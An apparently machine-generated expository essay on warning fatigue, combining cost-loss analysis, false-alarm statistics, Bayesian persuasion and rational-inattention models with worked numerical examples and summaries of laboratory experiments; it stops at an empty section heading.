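# Persuading rationally inattentive audiences and the economics of warning fatigue

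## Warnings, false alarms and persuasion

A warning is a message that a hazard may be coming, sent early enough for people to act. Weather services warn of tornadoes, hospital monitors sound when a patient's heart rhythm changes, and security software flags possible intruders on a network. In each case, a warner observes signs of the hazard and decides when to issue a warning, and an audience decides whether to attend to the warning and whether to take protective action.

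Many warnings turn out to be false, and people who receive a lot of them often respond less. This is usually called warning fatigue, whatever its cause. Economists suggest that ignoring some sources may be a sensible choice rather than a failing of the audience, because attention takes effort and the warnings may not be useful enough to justify it. They call such a choice rational inattention. Working out when it is sensible to ignore warnings requires two bodies of theory. Meteorologists developed most of the theory of when protection is worthwhile, and economists explained how far someone who controls information can use it to change what other people do.

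### When protection pays

In a simple example, a hazard strikes in 5% of periods, where a period might be a day or a hospital shift. Protection costs 20 per period and prevents the entire loss of 100 that the hazard would otherwise cause. An audience that never protects itself loses an average of 5 per period, while one that always does pays 20. Without further information, never protecting is much the better policy.

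If evidence raises the probability of the hazard to p, protecting still costs 20, while going without protection costs 100 × p on average. Protection is therefore worthwhile once p exceeds 20/100, or 20%. This figure, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents, is called the cost-loss threshold. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model back to work by Ångström in 1922 and lists some ratios from real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The example's threshold of 0.2 is higher than all of these, so its audience needs a higher probability of the hazard before protection is worthwhile.

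Richardson points out that the model is crude because it puts every outcome on one numerical scale and assumes that its user cares only about average expense over the long run. If a loss of 100 would ruin someone, they have good reason to protect themselves even when its probability is well below 20%.

With perfect warnings, the audience would pay 20 in the 5% of periods when the hazard comes and nothing otherwise, an average of 1 per period. Ignoring every warning costs 5 per period, so a warner can save this audience at most 4 per period.

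### Four measures of error

Real warners make mistakes. Suppose a detector sounds before 90% of hazards and in 10% of the periods when no hazard is coming. If 50 of 1,000 periods contain a hazard, the detector sounds before 45 of them. It also sounds in 95 of the 950 safe periods, so 95 of its 140 alarms are false.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of real hazards preceded by an alarm | 45 of 50, or 90% |
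| False-alarm rate | Share of hazard-free periods with an alarm | 95 of 950, or 10% |
| False-alarm ratio | Share of alarms that turn out false | 95 of 140, or 68% |
| Precision | Probability that the hazard is real, given an alarm | 45 of 140, or 32% |

The literature often confuses the false-alarm rate with the false-alarm ratio, though their values are very different. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) give the national "false alarm rate" for American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that only one warning in four came true. That figure is a false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false. *CORRIGENDUM: False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrected the paper two years later. The false-alarm rate, which is how often a warning goes out on a day without tornadoes, is far smaller and can't be worked out from the 0.76.

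How can a detector that is right nine times out of ten produce alarms that are wrong two times out of three? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. For a hazard with a 5% chance,

precision = (0.05 × hit rate) ÷ (0.05 × hit rate + 0.95 × false-alarm rate).

Safe periods outnumber hazardous ones by nineteen to one, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. A warner who wants more precise alarms should therefore usually work on reducing the false-alarm rate. Raising the detector's hit rate from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 32% to 34%, while halving its false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% increases precision to 49%.

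This becomes more extreme as the hazard gets rarer. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, of which about twenty belong to real attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, the share of true alarms would fall to about 58%. Axelsson admits that such results surprise him too. People tend to forget how rare the hazard is, which is the base-rate fallacy of his title.

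A high false-alarm ratio is not in itself a reason to ignore warnings. With the 90% detector, protecting at every alarm costs 20 in 14% of periods, or 2.8 per period on average, and the hazards that the detector misses add another 0.5. The total is 3.3 per period, against 5 for ignoring the detector. Although two alarms in three are false, acting on all of them is worthwhile because the chance that an alarm is true is 32%, above the 20% needed to justify protection.

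Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same arithmetic to Aesop. If six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 by running to the hillside, they give up $60 to protect three sheep worth $600 in total. The threshold is therefore 10%, and a boy who raises the alarm whenever he thinks a wolf is at least that likely could be wrong up to nine times in ten, if his evidence never gets any stronger. The villagers stopped responding when about two-thirds of his alarms had been false. On these prices they gave up too early, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's real mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were. Forecasters make the same case for some real hazards. A forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, accepts deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, when a miss is expensive.

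### A warner who wants more protection

The false alarms so far have been honest errors, but a warner can also issue them deliberately. It has some reason to, since it rarely pays the 20 for the precaution. A security company may sell the protection. A public agency may be blamed for a disaster but never for a wasted precaution. One household's precautions may also help its neighbours, a benefit the household ignores when deciding whether to take them.

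These motives differ in strength. A warner that fears only the blame for a missed hazard will sound the alarm on weak signs, but has no reason to do so in a period it knows to be safe. A warner that gains whenever people protect themselves has a reason to sound it even then. The standard model assumes this stronger motive and is used to work out how much protection such a warner can induce when the audience fully understands its motive and strategy.

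*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) answered the question with a courtroom example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the outcome in full.

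The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation reveals the whole truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation in between, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones then look guilty. The judge faces even odds on those 60 and convicts them all, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions and she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

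For warnings, the investigation becomes an alarm rule, which is the warner's policy on how likely an alarm is when the hazard is coming and when it is not. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) sets out the order of moves, which matters a good deal. The warner picks the rule, and the audience learns it, before chance determines whether the hazard is coming. The rule then produces an alarm or silence, and the audience revises its belief by Bayes' rule and decides whether to protect itself.

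Commitment means that the warner cannot depart from the rule once it sees what is coming. This restriction helps the warner. If it could decide afresh in every period, it would always sound the alarm, because it gains whenever the audience protects. The audience would then learn nothing from the alarm, so it would still put the chance of the hazard at 5% and would never protect. Alarms can persuade the audience only because the warner is bound to stay quiet in most safe periods.

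Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where something outside the model enforces such a promise. American law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone. Reputation can also hold a sender to its promise if it deals with many receivers over time. The assumption of commitment is close to true for a warner that publishes its criteria or fixes the sensitivity of an automatic detector in advance, but far from true when an official decides case by case in private. The model is still useful there because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no sender does better without commitment than with it, so their solution is an upper limit on what a warner can achieve by communicating with a rational audience.

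### The best rule when attention is free

In the running example, suppose the warner always knows whether the hazard is coming, so every false alarm is deliberate. The warner wants the audience to protect as often as possible, but the audience protects after an alarm only if precision is at least 20%.

The warner should begin by sounding the alarm before every real hazard, which makes the hit rate 100%. It gains nothing by missing a hazard, because sounding the alarm instead would increase both the number of alarms and their precision (the share that are followed by a real hazard).

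Next come the false alarms. Each one brings the warner some extra protection and lowers precision a little. While precision is above 20% there is room for more. Once it falls below 20% the audience stops responding to any alarm at all, true ones included. The warner therefore adds false alarms until precision is exactly 20%. (At that point protecting and not protecting cost the same on average, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is indifferent does what the sender prefers. A warner who distrusts the assumption can issue very slightly fewer false alarms.)

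With a hit rate of 100%, the condition is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × false-alarm rate) = 0.20,

and the false-alarm rate comes out at 4/19, or about 21%. Out of 100 periods, 5 contain a real hazard and an alarm, 20 contain a false alarm, and 75 pass in silence. Alarms sound in 25% of periods and 80% of them are false. Silence, on the other hand, is completely reliable.

The 25% can be derived more quickly. However the warner arranges its alarms, the audience's beliefs after alarms and silences must average the 5% it started with. Silence leaves a belief of zero, so alarms that each leave a belief of 20% can occur in at most 5/20, or 25%, of all periods.

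| Policy | Periods with an alarm | Precision | Audience's average expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience ignores all warnings | any | any | 5 |
| Perfect warnings | 5% | 100% | 1 |
| The 90% detector, used honestly | 14% | 32% | 3.3 |
| The warner's best rule | 25% | 20% | 5 |

The last column shows that the audience gains nothing from the warner's best rule. It pays 20 for protection in a quarter of all periods, an average of 5 per period, which is the same as it would pay without the warner. The hazard never catches it unprotected, but the 4 per period that honest warnings could have saved is all spent on the extra protection the warner wanted, in response to false alarms.

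Kamenica and Gentzkow's model does not require perfect foresight. They note that its "state of the world" can stand for the best evidence the sender can get. A warner with only the 90% detector can sound the alarm whenever the detector does and add some extra alarms. Precision reaches 20% when alarms sound in about 23% of periods. Poorer evidence leaves slightly less room for deliberate false alarms, because honest errors already take up some of it.

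The assumption about the audience matters more. The audience has to know the alarm rule and reason correctly about rare events, and Axelsson's examples suggest that people find such reasoning hard. An audience that forgot how rare the hazard is would take each alarm too seriously. A warner could then issue more false alarms than 21% and still be heeded, at least until the audience learned from experience.

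### What listening costs

All of this assumes that the audience can hear and understand a warning without effort. The economist Herbert Simon had questioned that idea forty years before Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, he observed that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up attention. He added that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and he suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them.

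The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model listens at no cost. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, note that the original model treats signals as costless, and they add a cost. But the prosecutor bears that cost, for running the investigation, and the judge still bears none for listening. Zhang (2024), in *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded*, calls the original setting "frictionless" and contrasts it with one in which the receiver may take in only part of what the sender has to say. In the running example, the warner's best rule leaves the audience with a gain of exactly zero from listening, so if listening has any cost, the audience does better not to listen.

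## When ignoring a warning is rational

Listening to a warning nearly always takes time that could have gone elsewhere, whether it means keeping a radio on, opening a message or walking to a patient's bedside. Rational inattention means choosing how much to learn by weighing the better decisions that information allows against the time and effort needed to take it in. The economist Christopher Sims gave the idea its standard form in 2003.

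People also ignore warnings out of ignorance, disbelief or laziness. They may never have heard of the warner, may think it is wrong more often than it is, or may know that a little effort would be worthwhile and still not make it. A rationally inattentive audience has none of these faults. It can know exactly what rule the warner uses to issue alarms, trust the warner completely and still leave the message unread because it expects reading to take more effort than it is worth.

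How to get people to heed a warning depends on why they ignore it. A better reputation may win over those who don't believe the warner, but it won't change the behavior of people who already trust the warner and find the message too long. They respond to a message that takes less effort to read or to higher stakes.

Acting on every alarm from the 90% detector, for example, saves the audience 1.7 per period. If monitoring the detector costs 2 per period, whether or not it sounds, the audience should switch it off, even though every alarm would be worth acting on.

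### Ignore, protect or check

The audience often hears the alarm with almost no effort, then decides how much effort to spend on it. A nurse can look at the patient before calling a doctor, and a security analyst can read the log before disconnecting a server. The time or money such a check takes is the checking cost. Suppose a check always reveals the truth early enough for the audience to protect itself.

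The audience then has three options after an alarm, and it is simplest to value each by how much better it is than ignoring the alarm:

- ignoring is worth 0;
- protecting at once is worth precision × 100 − 20, because it costs 20 and saves 100 if the alarm is true;
- checking first is worth precision × 80 − the checking cost, because the audience then pays for protection only when the alarm is true and gains 80 each time.

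With a checking cost of 10, the values are as follows.

| Precision | Ignore | Protect at once | Check first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −10 | −2 | Ignore |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 6 | Check |
| 32% | 0 | 12 | 15.6 | Check |
| 60% | 0 | 40 | 38 | Protect |

Ignoring a warning is best when precision is below 12.5%, because checking beats ignoring only if precision × 80 exceeds 10. Protecting at once is best when precision is above 50%, because it beats checking only if precision × 20 exceeds 10. Checking is best between those two thresholds.

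When the audience can check first, the cost-loss threshold of 20% no longer determines the best response. An alarm with a precision of 15% justifies checking, though it wouldn't justify protection on its own. An alarm with a precision of 40% would justify protection if checking were impossible, but the audience still does better to check first. Checking is most useful at a precision of exactly 20%, where protecting and ignoring would otherwise be equally good. A free check would be worth 16 there, so if checking costs more than 16, it is never the best option and the 20% threshold applies again.

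An audience that can check warnings is also harder to exploit. In the persuasion model, the warner's best rule produces alarms with a precision of 20% and leaves the audience with no gain. If checking costs 10, each of those alarms is worth 6 to the audience. The audience also stops protecting itself after false alarms, so the warner loses the extra protection it wanted.

All this depends on having time to check. If a tornado is two minutes away, looking for it may use up the time needed to reach a shelter, so the choice is again between taking shelter and ignoring the warning.

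### Putting a price on information

People can usually choose whether to read a headline, skim a bulletin or study the radar map, so a check that reveals everything for a fixed amount of effort is a simplification. To model how much effort each option takes, economists need a measure of how much someone has learned. Most applied work uses one from information theory, which Dean (2022) sets out in detail in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*.

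The measure starts from entropy, which describes how uncertain someone is. For a hazard with probability p,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the hazard is as likely as not. At 5% it is 0.20. Mutual information is the average amount by which attention reduces entropy:

mutual information = H(belief before) − average H(belief after).

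In the standard model, the audience pays a price λ for each unit of mutual information. At λ = 20, learning how a fair coin landed costs about 14. Learning for certain whether the 5% hazard is coming costs only about 4, because the audience is already fairly sure that it isn't. Dean notes that Sims's 2003 paper concentrated on a fixed limit to how much information a person could process. A price is easier than a fixed limit to compare with the costs of protection.

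The next table applies the price to the running example. The savings are relative to ignoring every warning.

| What the audience learns | Mutual information | Saving per period | Saving minus attention cost, λ = 20 | Saving minus attention cost, λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What the 90% detector shows | 0.080 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| The best amount at λ = 20 | 0.099 | 2.7 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
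| The whole truth | 0.199 | 4 | 0.03 | −3.9 |

At λ = 20, learning the whole truth is barely worthwhile, and the audience does better with partial attention. By Dean's formulas, it protects itself in about 6% of periods, which covers 78% of the hazards and about 2% of the safe periods. It could avoid the remaining mistakes by concentrating harder, but the extra effort would outweigh the benefit. A rational audience will therefore sometimes miss a hazard despite a perfectly clear warning.

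### When nobody learns anything

At λ = 40, every kind of attention in the table loses money. There are infinitely many other kinds, and a cheaper one might still make money. Dean gives a condition that determines whether any of them does.

Suppose that the audience never protects and learns nothing. Let C be the cost of protection and L the loss it prevents. Compared with doing nothing, protection gains L − C if the hazard is coming and loses C if it isn't. Divide each of these amounts by λ, take the exponential, and average the results using the audience's prior, which is the probability it gives the hazard before it learns anything. Learning nothing is optimal exactly when the average is no more than 1:

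p × e^((L − C)/λ) + (1 − p) × e^(−C/λ) ≤ 1.

Solving for p gives the highest prior at which nobody learns anything:

(1 − e^(−C/λ)) / (e^((L − C)/λ) − e^(−C/λ)).

In the running example, C is 20 and L is 100. At λ = 20, the cutoff is (1 − e^(−1)) / (e^4 − e^(−1)), or 1.2%, so a 5% hazard gets some attention. At λ = 40, the cutoff is 5.8%, so the same hazard gets none. The hazard stops getting attention when λ reaches about 36.

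The warner cannot solve this by offering better information. Even if it publishes a complete and perfectly accurate forecast for free, the audience still has to take it in, and λ measures the effort that requires. Attention also depends on the audience's prior. People who already put the chance at 10%, perhaps because it is the storm season, will give the forecast some attention even at λ = 40.

There is a cutoff because, as a hazard becomes rarer, the benefit of learning about it falls faster than the cost. At λ = 20, learning for certain whether a 5% hazard is present is worth 4 and costs just under 4. For a 1% hazard, it is worth 0.8 and costs 1.1. Partial attention costs less, but for hazards below 1.2%, even the best kind of partial attention costs more than it is worth.

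A second disadvantage of rare hazards is that people have to work out what to do about them, as well as whether they are coming. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) ask why hardly anyone had a plan ready when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, or when an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. In their model, people must plan for both normal times and a rare event, because there is no time to think once the event arrives. They have a limited capacity to process information and must divide it between the two plans.

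Rationally inattentive people divide their attention between normal times and a rare event so that the probability of each situation, multiplied by the average loss from poor decisions in it, is the same for both. If the rare event is a hundredth as likely as normal times, the average loss from poor decisions is therefore a hundred times larger when it happens. For the 5% hazard, which is a nineteenth as likely as a safe period, the loss would be nineteen times larger.

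Two features of the situation can change this result. If the right action in the emergency resembles the right action on an ordinary day, ordinary experience also prepares people for the emergency. Mackowiak and Wiederholt think this resemblance was missing at Fukushima, since running a reactor efficiently teaches little about running one after a tsunami has disabled its cooling system. People prepare less, however, when they benefit from doing what others do. Each person's neglect of the rare event then gives the others less reason to think about it, and if this effect is strong enough, nobody does. Mackowiak and Wiederholt suggest that companies have such an incentive because they are punished less for failing when others fail too.

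Their account of Fukushima is an interpretation rather than a test, because they did not measure how much thought the plant's operator gave to tsunamis. They also don't conclude that society always needs more preparation. People may give rare events too little attention, the right amount or too much, depending on how each person's payoff varies with what everyone else does. For people who issue warnings, the model implies that an audience can hear an alarm, believe it and still respond badly because it never found it worthwhile to make a plan.

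### Laboratory tests

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether someone ignored a warning for good reasons, because nobody observes how much effort attention takes them. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, addressed this by having students at New York University and Columbia make the same choices many times. In most of their tasks, a screen showed 100 balls, some red and some blue. The students knew how likely each possible number of red balls was and chose between options whose payoffs depended on the true number. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time, but very few did count. The others' mistakes show how much money they would give up to avoid the effort.

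Dean and Neligh first tested whether attention responds to incentives. They offered 28 students a safe option worth 50 points, with each point raising the chance of winning $20. A second option was worth slightly more than 50 points if the screen showed 51 red balls and clearly less if it showed 49. Students had little reason to look closely because they had so little to gain. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This gave students a reason to look, and those who found 51 red balls had a reason to take the second option. Its share of choices on screens with 51 red balls rose from 28% to 56%. That is hard to explain if attention is fixed, because adding an option should then never increase the share of an existing one.

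A second experiment, with 52 students, varied the reward for correctly telling 49 red balls from 51. As the reward rose from 5 points to 95, average accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. The behaviour of 81% of the students was consistent with weighing rewards against the effort of paying attention.

The students' behavior was much less consistent with a cost based on mutual information. Under that cost, a student who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right practically every time for 95 points. Because students differ in how difficult they find the task, averages can mislead, so Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the mutual-information cost implies in 66 of 221 comparisons, and faster in only 8. If warnings work the same way, raising the stakes will attract more attention, but less than the standard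 formula implies.

The third experiment comes closest to testing the no-learning condition. Dean and Neligh had 54 students judge whether 47 or 53 balls were red, for a reward of $10, and raised the probability of one answer from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. From each student's accuracy at even odds, they could work out how likely one answer had to be before that student should stop looking and always give it. The condition follows from a wider family of costs that Dean and Neligh call posterior separable, so it doesn't depend on the mutual-information formula.

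Only about 30% of the students who should have stopped looking, according to the theory, did so completely (35%, 27% and 29% at the three probabilities). Among those who should have kept looking, 0%, 7% and 13% stopped. The difference is in the predicted direction and is statistically significant for the first two probabilities. Dean and Neligh regard the 30% as a lower bound, since a student may look at the occasional screen they find easy and ignore the rest.

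The laboratory results may also understate how much people give up to pay attention elsewhere. The students had to stay until everyone had finished, so they gained little by hurrying, and unlike a nurse with several patients, they had no other work competing for their attention.

In these tasks the students were learning about balls, but an audience for warnings also has to judge the person who sends them. Buyers in some laboratory markets do adjust their attention to how sellers behave. But many subjects in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) did not respond to other people's incentives for accuracy, whether they were predicting how accurate others would be, combining conflicting answers from several people, or deciding how closely to look before hearing from someone else. In the persuasion model, the audience understands why the warner might exaggerate and discounts the warnings to match.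 People who overlook such incentives may listen too much to a warner with something to sell and too little to one with strong reason to be careful.

### People who are too sure to listen

People who weigh the effort of getting information against its benefits can still misjudge the benefits. Information seems less valuable to those who think they already know the answer. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, study overprecision, the tendency to think one's beliefs are more accurate than they are. Overprecise people will ignore information that would have been worth the effort, which Bosch-Rosa and colleagues call irrational inattention.

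In an online test of the idea, a representative sample of 1,200 German adults guessed the average age of the people in historical group photographs and estimated how far off each guess would be. For a photograph of physicists at the 1927 Solvay Conference, the average guess was wrong by 11 years, while participants expected an error of about 5.

Some participants then received feedback on whether they had been too sure or not sure enough. In the next round, everyone guessed again, saw the ages of fifteen people in the picture, and could then revise their guess. For half of them, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues scattered 85 irrelevant words among the ages, which made the same information harder to read.

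Participants who got no feedback and saw no irrelevant words moved about 60% of the way from their first guess towards the average of the ages they saw. Adding irrelevant words reduced this to about 46%, as rational inattention would predict. Telling participants they had been overconfident raised it to about 66%. This second effect is small but more interesting, because participants made more use of the same information, for the same reward, after learning how little they had known.

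Bosch-Rosa and colleagues also expected overprecision to do more harm when information was hard to read. They found this effect only in a later exploratory analysis, not in their preregistered one, so it needs a new test.

In the running example, the nearest equivalent is an audience that is too sure the hazard isn't coming. If it puts the chance at 1% when the true figure is 5%, its estimate is below the 1.2% cutoff and it learns nothing, even at λ = 20. It looks like a rationally inattentive audience, but it is losing money. Higher stakes may not fully solve the problem. In Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' model, a large enough reward can overcome the cost of attention but cannot remove the effect of overprecision. Their experiment kept rewards fixed, so it did not test this.

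### If mutual information is the wrong cost

Dean and Neligh's second experiment is one reason to doubt that mutual information measures the cost of attention. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, raise the more basic objection that the theorems behind mutual information come from communications engineering and don't obviously apply to a person deciding what to look at.

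Mutual information also treats any two equally likely possibilities as equally hard to tell apart, but people find similar ones harder to distinguish. Hébert and Woodford describe a classic experiment in which subjects had to say quickly whether a two-digit number was above or below a threshold such as 65. They were slower and made more mistakes when the number was close to the threshold. Someone judging whether a river will overtop its banks presumably has the same trouble when the forecast water level is close to the top of the bank.

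Dean and Neligh's fourth experiment suggests that whether the objection holds depends on the task. When students judged whether a screen had more or fewer red balls than a cutoff, they made more mistakes near the cutoff. When they had to find the most frequent letter in a grid and decide whether it came before or after a given point in the alphabet, the letter's distance from that point didn't affect how often they made mistakes. Mutual information may therefore be a tolerable approximation for warnings that people read as a code or category, such as a colour, but a poor one for warnings that require them to judge a quantity.

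Psychologists also object that attention isn't a single quantity. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023), in *The Economics of Attention*, describe it as a series of separate limits at different stages of mental processing. In a 1957 study they cite, people could follow only one of two passages played into different ears at the same time, but had little trouble with a single passage played at double speed. Two quiet alarms at once may therefore be harder to follow than one fast stream carrying the same information. Much attention is also automatic. People hear a siren without deciding to, though they can choose whether to find out why it is sounding. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz still think that economists can often treat attention as a single resource, citing early experiments by Daniel Kahneman in which people shifted effort between two tasks in response to the rewards.

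The cutoffs of 12.5% and 50% for ignoring, checking and protecting don't depend on the formula. They need only a checking cost. The upper limit on the value of listening doesn't depend on the formula either. No source can save this audience more than 4 per period, so if learning anything useful costs more than that, the audience should ignore every source, however good.

Some predictions about behaviour also hold for any attention cost. If the cost of protection and the loss both double, the audience should gather information that is at least as useful to it as before. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) extends this approach to several people whose decisions affect one another, and works out all the outcomes that rational inattention allows without assuming a particular way of learning. One requirement is that nobody could gain by acting differently given their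 information. It also finds that rational inattention leaves people worse off than if they were given the same information.

The no-learning cutoff is less secure. The figures of 1.2% and 5.8% apply only to the mutual-information cost, and some other costs may produce no cutoff. Suppose attention costs 100 times the average squared change in the audience's belief, another cost in the wider class that Hébert and Woodford discuss. In the running example, the audience would then give a little attention to any hazard, however rare. With a multiplier of 200, the cutoff is 7.5%, so the 5% hazard again gets no attention. A fixed fee for learning the whole truth also produces a cutoff, which is 12.5% if the fee is 10. Under all three costs, a high enough price leads a rational audience to ignore the 5% hazard entirely, but that price depends on a cost function that nobody has measured for real warnings.

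## How many false alarms a warner can afford

Under the warner's best rule in the persuasion model, the audience gains nothing overall by listening. In 100 periods, 5 true alarms save it 80 each and 20 false alarms waste 20 each, so it saves 400 and loses 400. If listening takes even slight effort, the audience does better to ignore the warner.

To keep its audience, the warner has to make listening worth the effort, and the obvious way is to issue fewer false alarms. The false-alarm ceiling is the highest false-alarm rate at which the audience still attends. When attention is free, the ceiling comes from requiring true alarms to save at least as much as false alarms waste:

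p × h × (L − C) ≥ (1 − p) × f × C.

Here p is the probability of the hazard, h the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate, C the cost of protection and L the loss it prevents. In the running example, where the warner announces every hazard, this gives the same 21% as before. Attention costs can lower or raise that figure, depending on what the audience uses its attention for.

### Paying to listen

A monitoring cost, k, is due in every period, whether or not an alarm sounds. The savings from true alarms now have to cover it as well as the false alarms, so

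f ≤ (p × h × (L − C) − k) ÷ ((1 − p) × C).

With every hazard announced, the running example gives these ceilings.

| Monitoring cost per period | False-alarm ceiling | Periods with an alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 15.8% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 15% | 33% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 100% |

At a monitoring cost of 4, even a perfect alarm is only just worth following.

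A very small cost does much less damage than the opening calculation might suggest. If k is 0.01, a warner that keeps the old rule loses its whole audience, but it can win everyone back by dropping one false alarm in 400.

Missed hazards also lower the ceiling on false alarms. The 90% detector has a false-alarm rate of 10%. When monitoring costs 1, its ceiling is 13.7%, so it is worth following. When monitoring costs 2, the ceiling falls to 8.4%, so the audience should switch the detector off.

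At every ceiling in the table, the audience's total expense is 5 per period, exactly what it would lose by ignoring the warner. With a monitoring cost of 1, for example, it spends 4 on protection and 1 on listening. The warner therefore bears the monitoring cost, because each extra unit of that cost means five fewer alarms per 100 periods that would have led to protection. A warner that wants more protection therefore benefits from making its warnings easier to follow.

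Dall'Ara (2025), in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, gives a general argument for why the warner leaves the audience no surplus. In his model, the audience first learns how the warner's signal works, then chooses how much effort to make, which determines its chance of seeing what the signal shows. Suppose the warner knows how burdensome the audience finds this effort. If listening were more than worth the effort, the warner would add false alarms until it reached the free-attention rule. But the audience gains nothing from that rule, so it would stop listening. The warner must therefore stop adding false alarms when listening is only just worth the effort.

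### Audiences with different costs

Protection is usually a greater burden for some people than for others. In *The Extensive Margin of Bayesian Persuasion*, Dall'Ara gives the example of a government that controls the media and wants people to stay at home during a pandemic. What the media report affects both whether people watch and whether viewers stay at home.

Suppose every household has a monitoring cost of 1 and a loss of 100. Under the rule that sounds the alarm in 20% of periods and announces every hazard, only households whose protection costs between 1.25 and 20 have reason to listen. A household that pays 20 for protection is indifferent about listening. One that pays 30 ignores the warner, because acting on the alarms would cost it more than it would save. A household that pays only 1 protects itself in every period, because waiting for alarms would save it just 0.8, less than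 the cost of monitoring.

Dall'Ara proves that listeners always form a range like this one. Those who would find the decision hardest without a warning gain most from listening. In the example, these are households whose protection costs about 5. The range also includes people the warner would rather not reach. A household whose protection costs 3 always protects itself if it isn't listening, but only a fifth of the time if it is.

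Households with different protection costs tolerate different false-alarm rates, so the warner has to decide which households to keep. Suppose half the households pay 20 for protection and half pay 30. If alarms sound in 20% of periods, only the first half listens, and households protect themselves in 10% of periods on average. Cutting alarms to 13.3% of periods lowers the false-alarm rate from 15.8% to 8.8% and persuades the other half to listen too, which raises average protection to 13.3% of periods.

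In Dall'Ara's model, the warner doesn't know any individual's costs, and the danger can take many values, like the level of a river. If the cutoffs at which people act cluster around a single peak, one optimal rule is to report low levels exactly and issue the same alarm for everything above some threshold. Under slightly stricter conditions, the warner sets a higher threshold when attention has a small cost, the same for everyone, than when it is free. People then learn more about moderately dangerous levels, and the alarm sounds less often.

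The warner's motive also matters. A broadcaster that sells advertising benefits from people's attention as well as from any protection that follows. Dall'Ara shows that such a warner can do at least as well with two grades of alarm as with any other rule. The extra grade lets it change how many people watch without changing how many act.

The proof covers only small attention costs. The underlying assumption that people attend more to more informative sources has some support. Dall'Ara cites studies in which informative advertisements raised awareness of a product, but he accepts that the relationship may hold only up to a point, because too much information can overwhelm people.

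### Paying for each alarm

Some attention costs arise only when an alarm sounds. A handling cost is the effort of dealing with an alarm that the audience acts on, such as filling in a form or calling a colleague, and it provides no further information. A checking cost is the effort of finding out whether the alarm is true, which the audience can choose to skip. If each cost is 10, they move the ceiling on false alarms in opposite directions.

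| | A true alarm saves | A false alarm wastes | False alarms one true alarm can pay for | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free attention | 80 | 20 | 4 | 21% |
| Handling cost of 10 | 70 | 30 | 2.3 | 12% |
| Checking cost of 10 | 70 | 10 | 7 | 37% |

Handling and checking each cost 10, so either one reduces what a true alarm saves from 80 to 70. On a false alarm, handling raises the audience's loss from the 20 wasted on protection to 30, while checking lowers it to 10 because the audience doesn't pay for protection.

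If alarms have a handling cost, acting on one costs 30 in total, so the audience requires a precision of at least 30/100, or 30%, and alarms can sound in at most 17% of periods. If the audience can check alarms, a precision of 12.5% is enough to make them worth attending to, and alarms can sound in up to 40% of periods.

A hospital or security team that wants staff to cope with more false alarms could therefore look for quick ways to check alarms. A check can raise the ceiling on false alarms above 21%, the limit when attention is free, provided it costs less than 16, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile. Shortening the paperwork also helps, but it cannot raise the ceiling above 21%.

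A false-alarm rate of 37% is the most the audience will tolerate, and it suits an agency that only fears missing a hazard. A company that sells protection gains nothing from alarms that people check and find to be false, so it does better with alarms precise enough that people act without checking. At a checking cost of 10, that requires a precision of 50%, which means a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. Alarms then sound in 10% of periods. The audience gains 3 per period even though it never checks, compared with 4 from perfect warnings.

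### Audiences with their own sources

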